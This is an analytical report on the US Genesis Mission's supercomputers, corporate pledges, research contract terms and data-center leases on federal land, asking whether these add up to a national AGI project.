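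A science program needs much less. Darío Gil said in December 2026 that the laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data and expertise rather than build leading models on their own, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The size of the laboratories' computers and the terms for sharing them with firms are therefore good evidence about which of the four views is right.

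### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

The Energy Department has traditionally bought its supercomputers through competitive bidding, and it is buying Discovery, a machine for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the same way. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build Discovery with AMD chips, and it should arrive in 2028.

Lux, also at Oak Ridge, follows a newer method in which the US Department of Energy and a company both invest and then share the machine. The department promised in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) that this would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months. It expected to have Lux in early 2026, but the machine was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. Lux opened in November, according to Amir's *AMD opens up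 its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

The thirteen months between Lux's announcement and opening are longer than the department planned, but Discovery will take at least twice as long. The financing may not be the only reason Lux is faster. Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery has to wait for a generation that AMD had not yet released.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux for the department, has published unusually clear sharing terms. Lux has more than 500 nodes, each with eight AI chips, and provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of that time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, public or private. AMD will use some of the paying users' half to develop and test its products, and will offer some to new partners it chooses. A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period, enough to run about 40 nodes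 continuously.

If officials divided the Genesis half equally among the mission's 297 projects, each would get about 5,900 node-hours, or one node running for eight months. That is generous for a small team testing a method. AMD gets to test its chips in a demanding public laboratory and has a chance to win customers from Nvidia.

The department put the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion. It does not appear to have published AMD's share of the cost of Lux or which partner legally owns the machine. Ownership matters less while the laboratory operates Lux and computing time is split equally, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute between the two partners.

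### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

The larger plans are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, where the US Department of Energy is working with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes three phases. Oracle would first give researchers access to computers it already had. A system called Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, would follow, and then one called Solstice, with 100,000.

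Argonne expected Equinox to be running in the first half of 2026, Verdict reported. Nvidia was still installing it in May, according to its *Powering the Next American Century*. In November, Amir described Lux as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which suggests Equinox was not yet open to users.

By May, Nvidia planned to build Solstice with 100,000 of its newer Vera Rubin chips instead of Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* put the Blackwell version's power at 200 megawatts, and the new chips will probably need more. Neither Nvidia nor the department seems to have announced a completion date.

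It is also unclear who will pay. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, wrote early on that nobody had explained who was paying for Solstice, where it would be housed or what research it was for. According to Verdict's report, Argonne plans to house both systems on its campus. On funding, the department has mentioned only "shared investments and shared computing power". It probably did not intend to pay for everything itself. If each chip cost $40,000, the chips alone would cost $4 billion, more than eight times what the Senate committee's draft would allow for the whole Genesis Mission in fiscal 2027.

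| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD MI430X; no public number | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Power | About 8 MW (estimate) | No public figure | About 20 MW (estimate) | 200 MW as first planned |
| Original date | Early 2026 | 2028 | First half of 2026 | None |
| Latest known status | Open, November 2026 | On order | Under installation, May 2026 | Planned |
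| Who pays | The department and AMD | The department | The department, Oracle and Nvidia; shares unknown | The department, Oracle and Nvidia; shares unknown |
| Who owns it | Unclear; Oak Ridge runs it for the department | The department, as the buyer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who gets the time | Half Genesis, half AMD and paying users | No company share announced | Terms not public | Terms not public |

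The two power estimates assume 2 kilowatts per chip, the ratio in the original plan for Solstice.

Nvidia's Ian Buck said that Solstice would perform 5,000 exaflops, five times as much as every computer on the Top500 list of supercomputers combined. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is misleading because the Top500 ranks computers on very precise arithmetic, whereas AI chips can work much faster with less precise numbers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* made a similar point about the earlier figure of 2,200 exaflops for both Argonne systems. Lux, for example, scored 0.22 exaflops on the Top500's test, which put it in 14th place, but its specifications list 40 exaflops for the least precise AI work, about 180 times as much.

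The department announced in 2025 that scientists would use Equinox and Solstice to "develop and train new frontier models" for open science. This is the best evidence in the computing plans for a larger ambition, but a year later Gil said that the laboratories would adapt other people's models. His statement is more recent and more specific. The department may have been loosely describing large scientific models, but Solstice would be large enough for a later government to train frontier models on it.

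### What the firms have pledged

Firms have co-financed these machines and also made pledges to the Genesis Mission Consortium. By December 2026, pledges from 70 partners totaled $2.5 billion. Eleven firms had committed $2.4 billion in October, a figure that must include most of July's $800 million, because otherwise the December total would exceed $3 billion. Based on these rounded figures, the other 59 or so partners account for only about $100 million.

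| Firm | Pledge | Kind of support | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Computing, staff and expertise | Five years |
| AMD | $500 million | AI tools and computing credits | No public period |
| OpenAI | $200 million | AI tools and computing credits | No public period |
| Eight others, including Anthropic and Google | $700 million | AI tools and computing credits | No public period |

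Some pledges are much smaller. In July IBM offered up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years, GovCon Wire reported, and Google pledged $40 million. The Department of Energy did not say how much of the July commitments was direct funding, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the total by type of contribution.

Nvidia has pledged $1 billion to US science over five years. Constantin (2026) covered the pledge in October in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. EconoTimes dates it to July, but that must be a mistake, because the July total was smaller than the pledge. According to the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”* (2026), the money will support university research, American quantum technology and cloud companies that serve the government. These cloud companies are probably Nvidia customers, so part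 of the pledge may return to Nvidia as sales.

The totals depend on how the donors value their credits. A firm may count a credit at its list price, at the discounted price a large customer would pay, or at the cost of providing it. Neither the department nor the firms appear to have said which they used. If prices keep falling, a pledge in dollars will also buy more computing each year, provided the donor charges the scientists current prices.

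If all $2.5 billion in pledges went on computing, delivered evenly over five years, and a modern AI chip rented for $4 an hour, the pledges would pay for 125 million chip-hours a year, or about 14,000 chips running all the time. At $2 an hour, they would pay for about 28,000 chips. That is several times the size of Lux and would be very useful to scientists. However, some of the pledges are for staff, quantum computers or access to models, and the rest are credits with different companies, which a laboratory could not combine into one large cluster.

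These pledges are small for the donors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, and in February 2026 it told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. At the midpoint, Alphabet would spend as much in five days as all 11 firms pledged in October, and as much in about two hours as Google pledged in July. The comparison is imperfect because the pledges also include services and staff time, but a company could still double or cancel a pledge of this size without changing its plans.

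The pledges also won't cover everything the laboratories need. Gil estimates that about 75% of the tokens used by their 40,000 scientists and engineers will have to come from open models to keep costs down. This should reduce the laboratories' dependence on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it should reduce their dependence on Nvidia less, since open models also need chips. Buck said that Nvidia takes part in more than 170 of the Phase I projects, more than half of all the projects in the program.

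### How large a training run the laboratories could manage

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is roughly:

chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that developers achieve. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

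Lux has about 4,000 chips, and each can perform 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with the 8-bit numbers that developers often use in training. Together they can theoretically perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> at 40% utilization. At the lower rate, they would perform about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days.

The best public example of a leading private cluster is the one OpenAI used for its GPT-6 Astra model. It had more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in Oracle's cloud, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). A Blackwell is about as fast as one of Lux's chips at this kind of arithmetic. A Vera Rubin chip is about three and a half times faster, by Nvidia's specifications.

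| Cluster | Chips | Operations per second per chip | 100-day run | Compared with Lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 4,000 | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's cluster at Oracle | 100,000 | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 25 |
| Solstice, as now planned | 100,000 | 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | about 90 |

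These are estimates of what each cluster could do. OpenAI has not said how long it trained GPT-6 Astra or how many of the chips it used at once. Utilization might be 30% or 50%, but the comparison stays the same if the change affects every cluster equally.

Lux would therefore need to be about 25 times larger to match OpenAI's cluster, and the government cannot use all of it. A 100-day run on the whole machine would take 1.2 million node-hours, more than two-thirds of the Genesis Mission's share for the year, leaving hundreds of research teams to split the rest. Some older laboratory supercomputers have many more chips than Lux, but their designers chose those chips largely for simulation, and scientists and weapons designers already use the machines heavily.

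Adapting a model takes much less computing power. In May, Buck described an open Nvidia model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 papers about fusion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of text. If the model had 100 billion parameters and each fusion paper had 10,000 tokens, one pass through those papers would take 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Lux could do that in about 75 seconds, and a hundred attempts would take just over two hours. Real projects take longer, mostly because people have to prepare the data and check the results, but Lux would have enough chips for them.

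Solstice is the exception. As planned, it could handle a training run three or four times larger than OpenAI's cluster could. That run would also far exceed the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that MacAskill proposes for training outside an international project. If Solstice were running today, the laboratories would have enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Solstice has not opened yet, and private clusters will be larger by the time it does. Oracle and Nvidia announced in October 2026 that they plan to expand Oracle's clusters to several gigawatts, and one gigawatt is five times the power first planned for Solstice. Oracle's commercial customers can already use Vera Rubin chips, so the laboratories will not get them first.

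### How large a national project could get

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated the upper limit on the size of a government AI project. Epoch assumed that the United States would spend the same share of its economy as it did on the Apollo program at its peak, about 0.8%, or roughly $240 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the project could have computing power equal to 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power and could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, some 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

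The formula above gives almost the same answer. An H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so 27 million of them at 40% utilization would perform 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. That is over 100 times what OpenAI's cluster could do, and about 30 times what Solstice could.

The yearly public budget that Epoch AI assumed now looks far too high. The Senate committee's draft for Genesis would provide about 0.2% of it. With a year left before the end of 2027, the government has not begun to assemble anything on that scale, and it could hardly order, power and connect that many chips in time.

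The assumption about money in general looks much better, because companies are spending it instead. Alphabet's spending forecast for 2026 alone is about three-quarters of Epoch AI's $240 billion. Epoch AI later estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, but these chips belong to many competing owners in several countries, and most are busy serving customers. A national project could still approach Epoch AI's figure within a few years, but it would have to take over existing private clusters, and their owners would be the main obstacle.

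### Which views the numbers favor

The numbers fit the Energy Department's account best. Lux is large enough to adapt models for hundreds of research projects but much too small to compete with OpenAI. The pledged credits, which are spread across many companies, suit the same kind of work. Officials secretly preparing to train a frontier model would be very unlikely to have given half of their first new machine to AMD and paying customers.

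The skeptics are also right that the firms have little reason to give up their independence for computing power, since they have far more computing power than the government does. The figures give weaker support to the skeptics' claim that the firms gain most. AMD gets valuable time on Lux, but it helped pay for the machine, and nobody can say whether it got a bargain without knowing how much it paid.

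The figures bear more on how a national AGI project could happen than on whether it will. The government would have to rent or seize private clusters, as it does in *AI 2027*, and the laboratories would contribute mainly staff and security. Lux would also be a poor place for secret work because it has the same security controls as the laboratory's older Frontier supercomputer, which allow export-controlled data but not yet data covered by the stricter rules on arms.

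A chartered corporation would face a similar difficulty. COMSAT could buy satellites from Hughes and launches from NASA, neither of which competed with it to sell telephone calls. An AI corporation would need chips from Nvidia or AMD and probably space in a cloud company's data centers, where it would compete with its own shareholders for capacity. Congress could give it Solstice to start with only if the department's agreement with Oracle and Nvidia allows it.

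That agreement could change this assessment more than any further pledge. If the department gets half of Solstice's time, as it does with Lux, it would have the equivalent of the whole machine for about 180 days a year. That would support a very large science program if the time were spread over many small jobs. If the department could claim the time in one block, it could run the 100-day training described above on a machine at a national laboratory, and the AGI forecast would become considerably more plausible.

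## Who directs the work and owns the results

The agreements the Energy Department has published for the Genesis Mission give it close control over the research it pays for and a free license to use much of what that research produces. They do not give it the right to direct the training of a developer's main models or to keep those models afterward. Without those rights, a large share of Solstice's time would be of limited use to the government.

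### What the 24 memoranda commit anyone to

In December 2025 the Department of Energy described its 24 MOUs as agreements with organizations "interested in collaborating". Some signatories already had projects with the department or its laboratories. Others had only answered a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks what companies could offer. Kratsios called all the agreements "new research partnerships", which overstated what some of them were.

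The department mentioned one technical condition, that products for the mission be "architecture-agnostic". This presumably means they should run on more than one company's hardware, which would help the laboratories change suppliers. The department announced no payments, deadlines or rights to results, so a signatory that did nothing further would probably not be breaking any promise.

By June 2026 the Department of Energy listed 66 partner organizations, including a New England grid operator, a rare-earth mining company and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Every December signatory except Anthropic was on the list. The list does not show what the organizations had agreed to do. The binding terms are in the later agreements that firms sign for specific projects.

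### The consortium's manager and members

RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, administers the Genesis Mission Consortium through its TechWerx unit, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). It works under a partnership intermediary agreement, in which an outside organization finds partners for an agency and helps them work with it. MeriTalk reported that the agreement is part of a pilot program to connect the department with start-ups, small businesses and researchers.

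RTI International's staff handle the consortium's daily operations, help arrange agreements and subawards, and organize its events and working groups. RTI's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* calls the consortium a "neutral coordination mechanism", which seems fair.

By July 2026 the consortium had 63 members, including the laboratories and NNSA sites, according to the Department of Energy. Members can join the four working groups, attend annual meetings and technology showcases, and get help finding partners and funding. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, signed an MOU before joining the consortium. The company writes in *From Partnership to Execution* (2026) that membership gave it "a formal seat in the working groups". It offered tests for scientific models, technical advice and AI agents for laboratory work. The academic publisher Wiley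 is sending members of its AI and data team to the groups on model validation and data management, according to Research Information's *Wiley joins US Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission Consortium*.

The department chose RTI to run the consortium, and neither mentions a board, member votes, shares or any property owned by the consortium. Members seem to gain influence mainly by taking part. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* reports that the working groups were to deal with data governance, compliance standards and model reliability, so that influence may still be worth having.

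However, the groups have no authority to order research. RTI International describes them as a way for members to form teams "under future project agreements", so funded work begins only when members sign a separate agreement.

### What a funded team signs

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the department's standard terms for the research awards. The agreements are templates, and a team may negotiate different terms. They apply to universities, companies and nonprofits that receive awards. The department funds its laboratories separately.

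The department's founding law authorizes it to make other transaction agreements. Each agreement combines a main contract with a list of objectives, a patent clause and a data clause. Depending on the form of the main contract, the team either receives a fixed payment for each milestone it completes or can draw federal money as needed to cover allowable costs.

The milestone form shows how the department directs a project. The two sides agree on the deliverables at the start. Officials have ten business days to accept or reject each one the team submits, and if they reject it they must explain why and let the team correct the problem. Money for the next milestone depends on their approval and on Congress having provided the funds. After six months the team faces a "go/no-go" review, for which a Phase I team must write an assessment comparing its results, costs and schedule with the plan.

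Between these checks, officials have less freedom to intervene. The department's technical representative can offer advice, but the team may ignore advice that falls outside the agreed work or would change its cost or timetable. Both sides must sign any change to the objectives, so an official could not, for example, move a fusion team to chip design without the team's consent.

The rules on foreign involvement are stricter. Foreign organizations may not take part without a waiver, and no participant may be owned or controlled by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Belarus or any other country the government adds to the list. The work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. New lead researchers need its approval before they start. If officials find a security risk, they may exclude a person or company, restrict access to data, take back a payment or end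 the agreement. A team cannot appeal the department's decision on a security review.

Officials may also visit the team's sites and examine any records relevant to the research. The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, have similar access. The team must keep its records for three years after its final report. These powers cover only the funded project, not a company's other work.

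Either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. If the department ends it, an official decides how much to pay for unfinished work, and the government owes nothing for other losses. The department can also end the agreement if a team misses a milestone, breaks the terms or goes bankrupt. These terms are somewhat lopsided, even though a company can leave just as quickly, because a small company might have hired people for a three-year project that the department could cancel within a month.

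If a dispute reaches a formal decision, the team can appeal only to a senior procurement official in the same department. The templates therefore give the government an advantage in disputes over payment or performance, but they still let the company withdraw.

### The "self-improving" clause

The purpose clause in the main contract includes "the development and deployment of self-improving AI models and integrated scientific workflows". Someone looking for an AGI project could easily take this wording as proof of one, because forecasts such as *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up its own development.

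The objectives that follow are much more ordinary:

1. The team signs its internal agreements within 30 days and attends a kickoff meeting.
2. It cleans and organizes scientific data so that researchers can train AI on it, and normally delivers the data to the American Science Cloud.
3. It uses the data to create an AI model with agreed capabilities, and makes the model available to scientists through the American Science Cloud.
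4. It submits its final reports and shows that it attended the required meetings.

No objective requires a model that changes its own weights, designs its successor or improves without people retraining it. Under the reimbursement form, a team that does not plan to prepare data or create a model can delete the second and third objectives, so it could complete an agreement about "self-improving AI models" without producing a model.

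The phrase probably comes from the 2025 law that funded early work on such models, since the department cites that law repeatedly in the templates. A team could still agree to build a self-improving system, because the template leaves the model's required functions blank. But most projects announced so far are for specialized scientific tools, so the clause is weak evidence of a larger plan.

The optional wording next to that blank may matter more for safety. It would require the model to have "capabilities for interpretability, control, and robustness against adversarial attacks". Interpretability means people can understand how the model reaches its answers. It is a pity that this part is optional, although a full set of safety tests would be excessive for a small model that predicts, say, the strength of an alloy.

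### Patents and data

The team and the department choose one of two patent clauses. Both let the team keep the inventions it makes during the funded work and give the government a permanent free license to use them, including on the American Science Cloud. The department also keeps its usual "march-in" rights, which let it, for example, require the owner of an unused invention to license it to someone else. Officials could have waived these rights, which would have made the templates more generous to companies.

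The team must also make any resulting products substantially in the United States unless it shows that this is not commercially feasible. If it breaks this rule, the department can take ownership of every invention from the award without compensation. This threatens a start-up whose main asset is a patent more than losing the next payment would.

The two patent clauses differ mostly in procedure. One follows the standard federal wording. The simplified one requires the team to report its inventions before requesting each milestone payment, and gives it at least 30 days to correct a failure to claim ownership. Under the standard clause, the team usually keeps a free license if the government takes over an invention. The simplified clause lacks this protection.

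The choice between the two data clauses matters more. Under the open clause, the government receives "unlimited rights" in everything the team delivers, so it can publish the data, change them and let anyone else do the same. Under the proprietary clause, the team can keep newly prepared data and model data confidential for as many years as the department approves. The government can use them during that period and receives unlimited rights when it ends. Summary reports, general test results and published research data are never confidential.

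The proprietary clause also restricts transfers abroad for two years after the award ends. During that time, a firm would need permission to license its results to a French company, for example, but it could publish them under a free license for everyone if export controls allowed it. The department seems mainly to want to stop a foreign competitor from getting results that American companies cannot.

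### The "AI Bridge" agreement

A team that works with a national laboratory also needs an agreement with the contractor that runs it. The department's template for this is the "AI Bridge" agreement, which is based on the same law as a CRADA and is only a few pages long. The department funds the laboratory directly and the firm contributes in kind, so the partners do not pay each other.

Each side follows the patent terms of its own agreement with the department. The firm has an option to negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions, as in a CRADA. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, but the department must approve any important change to the terms. Equipment belongs to whoever pays for it, and the partners may not buy it jointly.

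In the simpler of the two versions, neither side brings in confidential information, and both agree to release their data, source code and model weights under an open-source license. These terms would suit a university or a developer of open models, but a company that sells access to its best model would be unlikely to accept them.

The other version comes with a data use agreement, which protects confidential material and sets out who owns each part of an AI model. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the partners must also try to elicit dangerous behavior from it and assess the risks. They may then restrict access to the model or withhold it. The laboratory and the firm run this assessment themselves and do not appear to need the department's approval unless export controls or the foreign-ownership rules apply.

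### An example: adapting a firm's model with federal data

Suppose a model developer wins an award to help a laboratory predict when the hot gas in a fusion device will become unstable. The developer supplies a general model, and the laboratory supplies measurements from past experiments. They clean the measurements together and train the model further on them. The developer chooses the proprietary data clause, and the two sign the Bridge agreement along with a data use agreement.

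The firm still owns its original weights. The laboratory may use them for the project but needs a separate license to keep using them afterward.

The partners choose among three options for owning the adapted weights. The weights can belong to whoever developed them, they can belong to both partners jointly, or the firm can own the weights for the specific task while the laboratory owns the model's architecture and training code. The partners also decide who may offer the finished model to others. If the firm may offer it, the firm gets a permanent license to deploy the model in the United States, and the department and laboratory agree not to distribute the nonpublic parts outside the government for two years, except to contractors who promise confidentiality. If the department and laboratory may offer it, the firm may use the model but may share it only with its own contractors.

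These terms create a problem when the original model is commercial. The adapted weights are mostly the original weights with some changes, so nobody can run the adapted model without using the original. The government might have a permanent license to the adapted model but no lasting license to the original. Two of the three ownership options expressly make the partners' use of the adapted weights subject to the original model's license. But the firm must also certify that it has enough rights to put the adapted model on the American Science Cloud, and it could hardly do so if it planned to withdraw the original. A careful government lawyer would ask for a longer license to the original model before work began.

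The firm could reduce its risk by keeping the weights on its servers and giving scientists access to the model there, because the government's broadest rights apply only to data that a team delivers. Under the open clause, a firm that delivered a complete adapted model might give the government the right to publish it. The template calls for access "through" the American Science Cloud, which may allow this kind of hosting. Starting with an open model would avoid most of the problem, and Gil expects the laboratories to use open models for most of their work.

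The laboratory keeps control of the measurements, and the firm may use them only for the project. Training its next commercial model on them would break the agreement. The firm may use what the project creates, such as the cleaned data, for noncommercial internal research, but it must consult the laboratory before selling or distributing any of it.

These terms address part of the House Democrats' concern about data, but they may be hard to enforce. The partners must keep training logs and records of where their data came from. Officials can inspect records relevant to the project but have no general right to inspect the training data for the firm's other models, so they might never learn that a few thousand measurements had ended up there. The terms also cannot prevent engineers from remembering what they learned about the model's weaknesses.

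| Item | Owner | What the firm may do | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The firm | Use and sell them freely | Use them for the project; possibly more if the firm delivers a copy |
| Adapted weights | One partner, both jointly, or a split | Deploy them in the United States, or only use them itself, depending on the option | Use and modify them, subject to any limits in the original model's license |
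| Existing measurements | The laboratory or the government | Use them for the project | Continue using them as before |
| Newly cleaned data | Whoever prepared them, or both jointly | Use them for the project and noncommercial research | Use them at once; publish them when the confidential period ends |
| Invention by the firm's staff | The firm, if it claims ownership in time | Use, sell or license it, with US manufacturing | Use it free; in some cases force a license or take ownership |
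| Invention by laboratory staff | Depends on the laboratory's operating contract | Negotiate for an exclusive license | Depends on the same contract |

### Compared with shareholders and directors

In this example, the government can use the adapted model without paying, but it has not bought a stake in the firm. If the model became a great commercial success, the government would have no claim to the profits.

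| Power | In an ordinary company | The Energy Department under the templates |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing leaders | Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the chief executive | Approves new lead researchers and can exclude people from the project for security reasons |
| Setting goals | Directors approve the company's strategy and budget | Agrees on the project's goals and budget; cannot change the goals alone |
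| Inspecting records | Directors can normally see the company's records | Can see records relevant to the project |
| Stopping work | A majority of the board can stop any program | Can end its own support for the project with 30 days' notice |
| Approving a sale of the company | Shareholders normally vote | Must hear about certain changes of ownership, but has no vote |
| Sharing in profits | Shareholders receive dividends or sell their shares | No share |

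Within a project, the department has more power than COMSAT's public directors did, because a single official can refuse a payment or end an agreement. But those directors voted on the whole company's business, whereas the department has no say in a developer's largest training runs, its prices, its choice of customers or the release of its main models. Other parts of the government may have such powers, but not through these agreements.

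The department's leverage also depends on who receives the money. A university group or a start-up may need a Phase I award of up to $750,000 to pay its staff, so it will probably take the six-month review seriously. OpenAI has pledged more than 250 times that amount to the mission. Threatening to cancel an award would do little to influence a company of that size.

The samples also do not include a contract for the largest contributions, which are donated computing credits, although a team may be able to count such donations toward its share of a project's costs. The department does not appear to have published the terms on which Nvidia, OpenAI and the others will provide what they pledged. Those terms might let the donors decide which projects get their credits, or leave the choice to the department. A donor that chose the projects would have considerable influence over the research without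 owning any of the results.

The agreements for classified work could also differ considerably from the sample agreements, which cover research that the department expects to make public and give recipients no access to classified information. The NNSA could negotiate stronger rights to direct a developer's work on nuclear weapons. But the government would need a much larger contract, or a power that does not depend on the developer's consent, to make a developer change its main research program.

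## What the government controls when data centers are built on its land

A company that wants to build on federal land needs a lease, which the Energy Department can refuse to offer. The department could therefore ask for things it cannot get through a small research award, such as stricter security, a share of the computing time, or the right to test new models. It could also just collect rent and require the tenant to clean up when the lease ends. Strict terms would bring frontier developers closer to the national project that some forecasters expect, while a lease limited to rent and cleanup would be better evidence for those who doubt that forecast.

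The department's bargaining power depends largely on timing. A developer can choose private land until it signs a lease, and once it has spent billions of dollars on buildings, it can hold the department to that lease. Officials can ask for the most when their site has plentiful power and the developer cannot find another like it.

### The federal-land orders of 2025

President Joe Biden set demanding terms six days before leaving office, in *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Energy and Defense departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers able to train models about as good as the best of the day. As far as the law and the public interest allowed, the departments were to require tenants to:

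- pay fair market value for the land, plus the costs of environmental reviews, transmission lines and decommissioning
- follow federal standards for physical and computer security, including the security of model weights
- sign an MOU with the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks of models trained or run at the site
- report their investors, and limit the role of anyone officials considered a security risk
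- offer the government access to the models for national security, on terms no worse than market rates
- plan to offer spare computing to start-ups and small firms
- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour

Biden's terms would also have required applicants to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site. None of the Genesis research templates tells officials that much about a developer's main models. But Biden's terms did not give the government a share of the profits, a say in what the tenant trained or a veto over releases.

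Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, by signing *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House complained of "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). That complaint explains why he dropped the clean power rule, but not why he dropped the rules on model weights and testing.

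Trump's own order is mainly meant to get data centers built faster. He told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and told the Commerce Department to arrange support such as loans, grants and tax incentives. He also told the Energy and Interior departments to offer sites after consulting industry. He set no conditions on the models that tenants would train there, although the departments can still add them to individual leases.

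### How the department chose its sites

In April 2025, between the two orders, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 candidate sites, ranging from closed uranium plants to Los Alamos. The department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and the data centers to open by the end of 2027, which was close to Biden's timetable.

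The department asked companies whether tenants could share computing time with its researchers, and which federal data would help train new models. Such arrangements could have led to close ties between the companies and the laboratories. The department also said in-kind contributions might count toward a tenant's costs, so a developer could perhaps have paid part of its rent in computing time.

On July 24 the department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. In slides from the National Academies, it promised a competitive process at all four. But the largest project is at another site from the list of 16, the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio. The Energy and Commerce departments announced that project in March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) said in a fact sheet that parts of the deal came from a trade and investment agreement with Japan, and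 did not mention a competition.

| Site | Developer | Tenant | Planned power | Announced investment | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | OpenAI | At least 10 GW, including 9.2 GW of gas | $33.3 billion for gas plants; $4.2 billion for transmission | Groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026; federal lease apparently unfinished in August; permits pending |
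| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra building the power plant | None named | 2 GW of gas, 2.6 GW of batteries | Over $100 billion | Partnership signed in July 2026; federal lease unfinished in August; state approval pending |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, with DC BLOX | None named | 2 GW, from gas and later nuclear | No public figure | Lease negotiations began in July 2026 |
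| Idaho | None named | None named | No public plan | No public figure | Proposals due in November 2025; no public selection |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |

No data center has opened at any of the five sites, though the ceremonies and large sums can make the projects look further along. Pounds reported in late August, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department was concentrating on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. It may already have signed part of the Portsmouth lease, since it "is leasing" land there according to the March fact sheet.

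### Portsmouth

Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) describes the Portsmouth project's several layers of contracts. The Energy Department leases land to an affiliate of SB Energy. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and will lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI for 20 years, though Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the term as 10 years. That capacity is about 40 times the power first planned for Solstice, the largest of the laboratories' planned supercomputers.

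Nvidia will supply all the AI chips and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of losses on the first 4.25 gigawatts if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. For example, if a lease had a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion from a new tenant, Nvidia would pay the missing $3 billion, and OpenAI would owe Nvidia that amount. Nvidia could also take over the lease or help find a buyer.

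Axios noted that the deal could revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble, in which suppliers, customers and investors all depend on one another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but if lenders were sure it could, Nvidia would not need to guarantee the lease. Nvidia's publicly known rights if OpenAI gets into trouble are clearer than the landlord's, which is the important point for the government.

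OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of its total, to become available from 2028. That phase can rely mostly on existing electrical equipment. Later phases need new power plants and a transmission line about 50 miles long, and OpenAI says they also depend on permits and financing. The gas plant now under review would supply up to about 2 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the planned gas power. Its developer hopes to start building in early 2027.

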